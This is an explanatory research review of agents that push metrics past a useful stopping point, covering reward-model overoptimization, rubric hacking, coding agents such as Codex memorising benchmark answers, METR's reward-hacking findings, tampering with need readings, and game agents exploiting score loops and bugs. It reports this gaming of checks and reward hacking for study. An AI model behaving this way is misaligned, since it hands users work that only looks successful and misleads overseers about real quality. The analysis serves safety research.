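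Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy trained on data where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping, so further gains in the score can make answers worse. Noise in the score cannot explain the decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then true quality still rises by half of every gain in the proxy.

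*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the formula's logarithm is less certain than the rise and fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one should optimize given the data behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

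σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of K. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold reward followed the square root of log M closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Their tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they still need confirming in actual reinforcement learning.

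Over-optimization can happen even when the reward is capped. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets, so it cannot exceed 100 per cent. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and periodically tested it on a separate set of medical questions. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose.

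A stricter judge does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a cruder failure, in which judges gave credit for content missing from the answer. Better rubrics can postpone the decline. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on weak rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while models trained on refined ones held their gains for much longer.

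These curves come from learned or judged scores, whereas a program's running time is measured directly. The closest equivalent in engineering is overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of the same effect. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, and the quality it stands for is performance on new examples.

### One loop, three verdicts

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found that the standards conflicted on a real engineering task. An agent had to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person is reciting from a noisy transcript. It could run up to 30 experiments in an hour, keeping each change only if it reduced the error. The instructions also told it to stop after about 15 experiments without improvement. The researchers ran two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's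 Codex, three times each.

In the first study, the agents could see the correct answers for the recordings they were scored on. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex ran 16 to 30 and reached an average error about ten times lower, largely by writing the answers to individual recordings into its program. The instructions did not forbid this, but the researchers wanted a program that would work on new recordings, so by the intent standard Codex had gone too far.

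For the second study, the researchers kept 107 recordings hidden, stopped showing the correct answers after a miss, and told the agents about the hidden set. The memorized answers disappeared. Two Codex runs still continued for 20 and 22 experiments and cut the visible error to about 0.008, while the third stopped after eight with an error of 0.045. On the hidden recordings, excluding two with no recitation, the three runs had errors of 0.087, 0.079 and 0.088.

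The two longer runs went too far by the quality standard, because the visible error fell about sixfold while the hidden error hardly changed. They probably also went too far by the cost standard, though little was lost, since Codex's experiments had taken only about a minute each in the first study. Whether they went too far by the intent standard is less clear. The agents did what the instructions allowed, which was up to 30 experiments, but the researchers afterwards called the extra work "wasted effort, not poison". Stopping early didn't guarantee a better program either. Claude ran 7 to 12 experiments in this study, and its average error on the same hidden recordings was 0.121, against 0.085 for Codex. Three runs per agent on one task are not enough to establish a general difference between the two agents.

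### Persistence and reward hacking

The longer Codex runs in the second study pushed the metric without over-optimizing it, since the score kept improving and quality did not fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader definition of over-optimization that includes the plateau as well as the later decline. Counting only the decline separates wasted effort from damage. The rubric-trained models were damaged, since their answers got worse as training continued.

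Persistence means continuing to work, whether or not a score rises. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents fixing software bugs and checked every intermediate version of the fix against hidden tests. The model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. These commands accounted for 42 per cent of the runs' cost in one scaffold and 66 per cent in another. In 80 to 87 per cent of cases in the first scaffold, the model then submitted the fix it already had. The agent had no score to raise, and most of the extra commands were more tests and cleanup.

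Some of that work was useful. Stopping runs early after a passing test lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.3 points in the first scaffold and by 2.8 points in the second, where the agent changed its fix more often after a pass. Whether 2.8 points justify the extra work depends on the value of a solved task, which Yang, Xue and colleagues deliberately leave open. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changes made after a pass broke more fixes than they repaired.

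Reward hacking is about how an agent gets its score, and it can be over quickly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted the best known design, which is public and has 60 comparisons, without any search of its own and received full marks. It had no higher score to pursue, so this was reward hacking without metric pushing. Codex's memorized answers in the first study were both reward hacking and metric pushing.

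### Hard cases

Someone trying to break a world record may fail hundreds of times first. Suppose an attempt costs $15 and has a 1 per cent chance of setting a record worth $2,000. An attempt is then worth $20 on average, so another is reasonable even after a long run of failures, as long as the chance stays above 0.75 per cent. Once the record is broken, a further small improvement is usually worth far less. An agent that keeps lowering its own record may then be pushing the metric, even though its earlier persistence was sensible.

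A mathematical bound improved in the fifth decimal place, as in the run on Erdős's constant, easily passes the quality standard, because the score for a valid bound is the same as its quality. It is harder to judge how much the improvement matters. A mathematician might value a new method that happens to improve the fifth decimal place but care very little about the same gain from a longer computer search, so the size of the gain isn't enough to determine whether the agent should have stopped.

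A Kaggle entry that gains 0.0001 may not have really improved. On a test set of 10,000 rows, 0.0001 of accuracy is one more correct answer. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that choosing between solutions by their scores on the developer's own validation data picked the better one only 72.2 per cent of the time. A small change can even move the validation and test scores in opposite directions. *Dense Feature Representation over Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports that one change in a 2026 recommendation contest lowered the validation score by 0.00031 and raised the test score by 0.000631. Validation scores are also more reliable on some data than on others. *AgentGA* (2026) traced four runs of an agent that improves its own contest entries. In the two best-ranked runs, 20 of 31 steps moved the entry up the leaderboard and 6 moved it down. In the two worst-ranked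 runs, the agent's internal score predicted leaderboard changes less well, possibly because the development data did not resemble the test data.

Contest rules can also remove the risk of trying again. The leaderboard in the recommendation contest kept each team's best result, so another submission could never lower the displayed score. Kaggle guards against tuning to the public leaderboard by ranking entries on a second, hidden test set, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) notes that such tuning can backfire badly when the hidden results appear. Even when a gain is real, the entrant and the contest's host may value it very differently. Every medal in the cactus contest required a perfect score, so one more correct photograph could decide a medal but would hardly matter to someone who wanted to count cacti.

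An agent told only to make a program as fast as possible has no stopping point. The cost standard can supply one, but only if the agent knows how the program will be used. Saving 10 milliseconds on a program that runs a million times a day frees nearly three hours of computing daily, but the same saving on a program that runs once a day is not worth a single experiment. The instruction also doesn't specify which methods are allowed. Shao and colleagues point out that caching, or storing results for reuse, is ordinary optimization, but that reusing outputs from the warm-up phase can invalidate a timing test. An agent that did this would be hacking the reward, even if it followed the instruction literally.

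Agents can also stop too early. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) asked language models to speed up loops in programs and to stop when they saw no promising changes left. The models tended to stop after one large speedup or several failed attempts, so the researchers added a prompt telling them to keep exploring.

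## The argument that uncapped rewards produce agents that do not stop

The loop-scheduling models stopped too early and needed a prompt to keep going, but writers on AI safety have mostly worried about agents that don't stop. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". In their running example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot might base its reward on how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes up with the amount of cleaning. The robot may then use more than it needs, or pour bleach down the drain, because its reward keeps rising after the office is clean.

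That warning was about reward hacking. Extending it to agents that push a legitimate score past the reasonable stopping point takes five premises:

1. The agent can always raise the score further.
2. Training rewards every further gain, however small.
3. The agent learns a habit of continuing as well as the skills for the task.
4. The habit carries over to tasks where a good-enough result would do.
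5. No other part of training removes the habit.

The list combines claims from several authors, most of whom defend only one or two, but the argument depends on all five. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Even if the argument fails, agents might overwork for reasons unrelated to uncapped rewards, such as a prompt that tells them to.

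### Scores that plateau

People often find room for improvement long after a record looks hard to beat. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, that built on one discovery by an OpenAI model.

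But those six records lie within 5 per cent of each other. Some scores, like the speed of a GPU kernel or the bound on Erdős's constant, eventually reach a hard limit, after which training has no further gains to reinforce.

A reward plateau removes the incentive to continue, but it doesn't train the agent to stop. Suppose four rollouts all reach the fastest speed the hardware allows. Two submit immediately, and two run ten more experiments that bring no improvement. All four earn the same reward, so the update doesn't reinforce either choice over the other.

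Noise can give an agent a reason to continue. Suppose timings are normally distributed and the reward is the best timing the agent records. An agent that times the same program four times will on average beat an agent that times it once by about one standard deviation, and ten timings raise the expected advantage to about 1.5 standard deviations. The advantage disappears if the grader does its own timing of the submitted program.

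### Attempts that end

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so training can reinforce a tiny late gain as strongly as a large early one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the more general principle that training should favour cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. So if running one more experiment tends to raise the score, training should strengthen whatever in the network leads the agent to run it.

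In the earlier example, a user paid $15 per experiment and valued a point at $10, so they wanted three experiments. The table shows what GRPO would do under three different rewards with four rollouts that ran three, four, five and six experiments respectively.

| Experiments | Points | Net benefit to the user | Advantage, uncapped | Advantage, capped at 14 points | Advantage, minus 1.5 points per experiment |
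|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | $95 | −1.59 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 15 | $90 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 15.5 | $80 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 15.75 | $67.50 | 1.03 | 0 | −1.49 |

With an uncapped reward, the advantages are in exactly the reverse order of the user's net benefit. The cap removes the incentive to run six experiments but gives the agent no reason to prefer three. Only a reward that includes the price of an experiment puts the advantages in the same order as the net benefit.

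Real rollouts have a time limit, however, so the agent never receives a reward for working indefinitely. Rohin Shah, who leads artificial general intelligence safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expects developers to run reinforcement learning over attempts of a week or a month at most. He thinks a system trained that way will by default learn to get as high a score as it can within that span. He doesn't think this would by default produce the much longer-term goals that could lead an AI to seize power, though he considers that outcome plausible enough to work on.

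Shah was discussing catastrophe, and the behavior he expects by default is already close to metric pushing. Most users would want an agent to stop before it spent a whole week to gain 0.01. A time limit can teach an agent when it has to submit, but not how large a gain justifies another hour of work. It is also unclear how the agent would respond to a longer limit than it had in training. It might spread its work over the extra time or submit after about as long as it used to.

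### Habits without wants

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. An agent can be trained on a score without having that score as its goal. OpenAI reports that a model it trained for long-running tasks often kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. This behavior fits a learned habit of continuing, but the model was probably also more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not separate the two explanations.

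Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known objection to the idea that agents come to want reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and taking it to the bin. Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to pursue reward than to expect it to pursue blue walls if the room had them. He adds that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce agents that aim at it, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing organisms that pursue it as such.

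Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of their environment. He says that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen an agent's thinking about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. He had also not yet analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model. Current language-model agents usually start from pretraining and train on many kinds of task, so his argument is less secure for them than for a robot with one job.

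An agent can develop a habit of continuing without wanting reward. If rollouts that run another experiment earn more, training strengthens the computations that lead to another experiment, which is the process Turner describes. His essay therefore undermines the idea that the agent craves points, but it is consistent with an agent that habitually tries again.

A more serious problem is that every rollout the agent ends itself includes a decision to stop. A high-scoring rollout with six experiments contains five decisions to continue and one to submit, and training strengthens all of them. The agent might learn to keep experimenting, to submit after about six experiments, or to submit once the gains get small, and the reward is compatible with all three. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that approximation, estimation and optimization errors prevent trained models from perfectly satisfying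 their objective, which is another reason not to infer the agent's behaviour from its reward.

Training scores aren't enough to determine what an agent learned. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes three kinds of AI that could all behave alike in training. Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself or something close to it. Schemers want influence after training because it serves a long-term goal of their own. Kludges have a mix of tendencies fitted to the training tasks. A habit of not stopping fits most naturally with kludges, which is a reason to doubt that it extends far beyond tasks like those in training.

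### Tasks where enough would do

The economist Herbert Simon called behaviour satisficing when it aims at a result that meets a certain standard, the aspiration level, instead of the best possible result. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule of this kind:

value of an action = (its share of past trials) × (its average result − aspiration level)

Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest value, where an action's value is its share of past trials multiplied by its average score minus an aspiration level. Action A averages 8 points and has had 60 of 100 trials, while action B averages 7 and has had 40. With an aspiration level of 7.5, A has a value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and B has a value of 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so the agent settles on A. With a level of 10, both have a value of −1.2. Trying either action then increases its share of the trials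 and lowers its value, so the agent keeps switching. The paper finds that exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high.

An agent trained only on scores without a pass mark might apply an unreachable standard to tasks where a modest result would do. This would look the same as a habit of continuing. The difference would show if the user named a sufficient score, because an agent working toward a standard might adopt that score as its new one and stop there.

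Most evidence that tendencies carry over from training concerns reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes how models cheated on its tests. Models receive no reward on these tests, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of what they learned in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It measures how often the models scored well by taking actions that the developer or user did not intend, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. The rate rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. It rose by an average of 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on other tasks, perhaps because much of the training was on code.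 If so, the tendency carried over mostly to tasks that resembled the training.

An agent may also push a score only when it can see one. METR found that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, hacked rewards more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a larger set of tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which METR thinks may have made the function easier to bypass and led the model to consider cheating. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks might be harder and that the two sets use different scaffolds. In addition, HCAST caps every score at 1 and often scores only pass or fail. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of pursuing one without a low ceiling.

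Models sometimes overshoot a target even when overshooting lowers their score. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple 100-step simulations. In one kind, the model had to keep a quantity near a target. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but once the quantity strayed outside a tolerance band, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance from the target. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then started ignoring targets, neglecting one of two goals or consuming more and more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that some of this may come from models repeating their own earlier moves. Such repetition would produce runaway behaviour without any uncapped reward in training, and the experiment did not compare models with different training.

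### The rest of training

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes the strongest claim for the last premise. It argues that systems built on optimization lack the means to suspend their activity when a norm requires it, and lists "unwarranted continuation" among the resulting failures. But today's agents do stop, as they did in most attempts at Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks. This shows that optimization can produce a system that ends its own work, though not that the agents stopped at the right point.

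Other parts of training could also teach restraint. Developers train language models on human preferences, and people who dislike padded answers or needless changes will rate them down. A length penalty, which subtracts reward for longer work, also encourages restraint, and the last column of the table shows how well this can work when the penalty is the right size. The penalty has to measure the right thing, though. An agent can start a ten-hour training run with one short command, so a penalty on the number of words it writes would hardly reflect the computing time it uses.

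How much of a model's restraint carries over to a new task probably depends on which part of training the task resembles. METR thinks its test environments are more like the ones where developers train models to get high scores than the ones where they train models to follow instructions. It says more instruction training in more varied environments might be enough to remove the cheating. Developers already have a commercial reason to remove it, yet METR saw it in models from several companies, which suggests this is not easy.

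Telling a model to behave is a weaker remedy than training it to, and the evidence on instructions is mixed. METR tried several versions of the prompt for one engineering task, running o3 20 times on each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives these rates:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
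| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success telling models not to exploit specific features of the environment, which substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Naming a sufficient score may therefore work better than asking the agent not to overdo it, though neither test measured when agents stopped.

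Removing the tendency may not be necessary. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a relatively safe motive connected to its score, and neutralising that motive during use by satisfying it easily. If this worked, the tendency could survive training and do little harm.

### Four rival hypotheses

Training on an uncapped reward could change an agent's stopping behaviour in several ways, or leave it unchanged. The table compares the agent with a copy trained on a capped reward.

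| Hypothesis | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A general habit of continuing | The uncapped agent works further past the reasonable stopping point, whether or not it can see a score |
| Pushing only where a metric is visible | It works further past that point when it can see a score, and stops like the capped agent when it can't |
| Better skill, no change in stopping | It scores higher, but stops when the next gain has fallen to the same size |
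| Stopping too early | It submits while further experiments would still be worth their cost |

The length of a run is a poor guide to whether an agent has learned a general habit of continuing, because a more skilled agent may also work longer if it keeps finding improvements worth making. Tasks with a fixed target are more informative. On these tasks, a skilled agent should reach the target and finish sooner, while an agent with a general habit of continuing would keep working after reaching it.

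Training with an uncapped reward could also produce agents that stop too early. A late experiment can break a program that already works, and an agent that runs out of time before submitting may earn nothing. If these losses are common in training, submitting early becomes the safer choice. A weak agent may also be right to stop, because its next experiment is unlikely to help. The same agent could stop too early on hard research problems and keep pushing a visible metric on easy ones, so researchers have to test the hypotheses on several kinds of task.

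### Isolating the shape of the reward

Comparing two released models can't show whether uncapped rewards produce agents that do not stop, because developers usually change the training data, rewards and model size together. Capability alone can matter a great deal. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an experiment in which researchers made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is better, but it still measures the effect of that training as a whole. The models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study trained partly on mathematics and coding problems, where rewards are usually pass or fail, so the increase in cheating after training is not evidence about uncapped scores. Some of the models were also too weak beforehand to cheat on the more complicated tasks, and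 one pair differed in preference training as well.

A cleaner experiment would compare copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same prompts, scaffold and time limits. One copy would be trained with an uncapped reward, and another with the same reward capped low enough for whole groups of rollouts to reach the cap. A third copy would get no reinforcement learning, to show how much of the behaviour was there before it.

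The capped copy stops learning from a task once all its rollouts reach the cap, so it will probably end up less skilled. Researchers should therefore compare the copies when they reach the same level on a separate test of skill, even if one needs more training to get there. They could also give both copies the same finished program and a record of every experiment so far, then let them decide whether to continue. Skill would matter less in that test because neither copy had to produce the program.

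Asking each copy to predict the gain from its next experiment would help separate habit from misjudgement. In the earlier example, an experiment has to bring at least 1.5 points to be worth running. An agent that knows this, predicts a gain of 0.5 points and runs the experiment anyway is pushing the metric, whereas one that predicts 3 points and gets 0.5 has made a bad forecast.

After training, researchers should test each copy with different prompts and scaffolds. The prompt could be neutral, ask the agent to keep improving, or name a sufficient score. The score could be visible or hidden, and the scaffold could restart the agent after it submits or let it stop. That makes 12 conditions per copy. If both copies overwork equally, and only when the scaffold restarts them, the scaffold is the likely cause. If the uncapped copy overworks more under every prompt and with either scaffold, the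 shape of the reward is the best explanation, provided the result holds when the researchers repeat the training from different random starting points.

A copy of an agent trained with a capped reward may stop without having learned when to stop. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO in small grid worlds and rewarded them for reducing three internal needs. The reward at each step was the drop in total need, so if the need fell from 10 to 6 and then to 3, the rewards were 4 and 3, and their sum could never exceed the starting need of 10. The paper describes agents that tampered with the need readings instead of solving the task, although solving it would have earned more than that limit on every layout the researchers sampled. Researchers could check why a capped copy stopped by making each point worth ten times as much. An agent that weighs gains against costs should then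 go back to work, while one that has only learned to submit at a certain score would not.

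## What game-playing agents did with unlimited points

The first well-known cases of agents that kept collecting points after they stopped doing what the designers wanted came from games. The evidence goes back to 2016, but no study trained two copies of one agent that differed only in a cap on the reward. The studies still show where agents kept going and what ended their play.

### Points that reappear

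OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers trained the agent on the score because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

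A cap on the score would probably not have made the boat finish the race. If the researchers had capped the reward at the average human score, the circling boat would have reached the cap too and earned as much as a boat that finished, so training would not have favored finishing. OpenAI's proposed remedies addressed what the reward measures. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, people could judge its episodes, or it could train on many racing games and infer that the point is to finish. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

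Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two loops in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. They trained with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by trial and selection instead of a policy gradient. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network with small random changes to its 1.7 million parameters, and each copy played one game. The algorithm then moved the network towards the 50 copies with the highest scores:

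θ ← θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random change that produced the best copy, σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w get smaller from the best copy to the fiftieth. The researchers did not clip rewards, but the weights depend only on a copy's rank, so a copy that comes first with a million points moves the network no further than one that comes first with 10,000.

In one loop, the agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

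The other loop used a bug in Q\*bert. After completing the first level, the agent hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the next level, and the agent gained close to a million points within the limit of 25,000 steps. It could not trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so they evidently did not exploit the bug.

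The same method also produced agents that missed easy points. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right. It did not learn to react when its oxygen ran low, and it soon died.

Toromanoff and colleagues saw loops in agents trained on clipped rewards. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and their agent learned to collect it repeatedly until time ran out. They observed very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next.

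The boat outscored human players by looping, but the loop in Bank Heist kept the agent from reaching a good score. An agent that was good at maximizing points would have left that loop. The Bank Heist agent was stuck because it had not explored enough to find anything better, so its behavior is weak evidence of an excessive drive for points.

### Playing without a clock

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through underground rooms, and a player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for games like this. The algorithm keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, acts at random from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. It replaces its route to a known situation when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.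 A route that scores even one more point therefore replaces the old one, no matter how much longer it takes.

This search stage used no neural network. In a later stage, the researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning to reproduce and improve on the best routes while they added random disturbances. They started the network near the end of a route and moved the starting point back as the network mastered each part.

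The search also found a sequence of actions that exploits a bug, letting the player stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of 100 search runs without any game-specific knowledge, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the networks. Another version of the search could tell which level it was on and preferred to explore from the highest one. It spent less time in the treasure room, although the gems were worth the same.

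The networks trained from this second version averaged 666,474 points. Many games ended with the agent still alive at the default limit of 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. When the researchers removed the limit, the best single run scored 18,003,200 points and completed 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours before the agent lost its last life. At its average pace, the agent would have passed the human record of 1,219,200 after about two hours. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later reported an average of 1,731,645 points within the time limit. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million after about 58 hours of play.

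These scores reflect the game's design more than the agent's determination. Every level after the third is nearly identical, apart from the score on the screen and the timing of hazards such as laser beams, so an agent that can reliably finish the third level can finish the next thousand in much the same way. The 2019 networks learned from routes that ended with the third level, yet they solved 49.7 levels on average under the time limit. The total score grew with playing time, and the researchers had chosen to let the game run on. In Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000 points, the later agents averaged 102,571, so a longer game could have added very little.

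Toromanoff and colleagues lifted the clock across the whole Atari collection. They trained two agents on 61 games: Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own Rainbow-IQN. Episodes could last up to 100 hours in training as well as testing, though an episode ended after five minutes without any reward. They compared the results with human world records, which exist for 58 of the games, using

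s = (a − r) / |w − r|

where a is the agent's score, r is the score of random play, and w is the world record. In Space Invaders, for instance, random play scores 136 and the record is 621,535, so a score of 7,385 comes to about 1.2 per cent. The table gives results after 200 million frames of training.

| Time limit in testing | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above the record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above the record |
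|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| 100 hours | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The longest time limit allows 1,200 times as much play as the shortest, but it raised Rainbow-IQN's median by only about half a percentage point. In most games, the agents were held back by dying or getting stuck, not by the time limit.

Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in only three games, Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, which were among the four in which it beat the record. In Asteroids it learned to survive and could play without end in all five training runs, while Rainbow could not in any of them. Both agents trained on clipped rewards under the same rules, so the difference came from the learning algorithm, not the reward.

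An endless game doesn't guarantee a high score either. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average scores on Atlantis after 10 million frames of training of 664,529 for DreamerV3, 556,845 for the paper's own algorithm, MR.Q, 80,837 for Rainbow, 7,365 for DQN and 2,000 for PPO. Toromanoff and colleagues list 22,188 for random play, so DQN and PPO appear to have done worse than random play, though the test conditions may not match.

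The software can also impose a ceiling the game's designers never planned. When the score in Asterix reaches a million, the emulator gives a reward of minus one million and the score restarts from zero. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent was playing almost perfectly, but its reported score jumped between zero and a million. Reward clipping reduced the penalty to −1, so the agent had little reason to avoid it. An agent trained on raw points would have had a strong reason to stop just short of a million.

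Toromanoff and colleagues' five-minute rule is a simple way to decide when to stop. They needed it because an emulator fault could leave a game such as BattleZone running for more than 20 hours with no reward and no end. The rule ends play that earns nothing for five minutes, but it can't end a loop like the one in Bank Heist, where another small reward always arrives in time.

### Recent agents trained on game scores

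Toromanoff and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers should not limit episode length, but time limits and reward clipping are still common. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains agents for 200 million frames per game and ends every episode after 30 minutes of play. *AtariBench* (2026) tests models that process both images and text, and compares them with specialized reinforcement-learning agents. Those agents learned from clipped rewards and are scored on raw points over 30 seconds of play.

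*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), the closest recent example of training on a game's own score, trained a small visual agent, RTC-2B, on 395 browser games. RTC-2B first learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, and then continued with reinforcement learning in the games. A coding agent found the score variable in each game's source code, and an added line of code let the training software read it as the reward. The researchers accepted only scores that the game itself maintained, not invented formulas, proxy measures or partial sums. RTC-2B never received the source code or the score reader, but it could see any score shown on the screen.

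The collection includes versions of Snake, Tetris and Flappy Bird, where a game typically continues until the player makes a mistake. An agent that learns to avoid mistakes will therefore play longer games, whether or not it has also learned a habit of continuing.

### Winning by half a point in Go

Go is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because every finished game has both a winner and a margin, and a developer can reward either. Players place stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end. The player who moves second typically gets 7.5 extra points to compensate.

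In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis explaining that the program maximizes its probability of winning, not the size of the margin. One narrow win proves little on its own, but *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes the same tendency in AlphaGo's successors and similar programs, which choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

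Once a win is nearly certain, every move that preserves it is worth about the same to the program. It therefore chooses weaker moves while ahead out of indifference, not to economize. Its reward doesn't favour moves that keep more points and, like other capped rewards, gives it no reason to finish quickly.

A win-only reward also affects how an agent plays when it is losing. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go software developer Kierulf discusses AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match. Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. A program rewarded only for winning isn't penalized for losing by more, so it may gamble on moves that are almost certain to fail. The same could happen to any agent that no longer expects to reach its pass mark.

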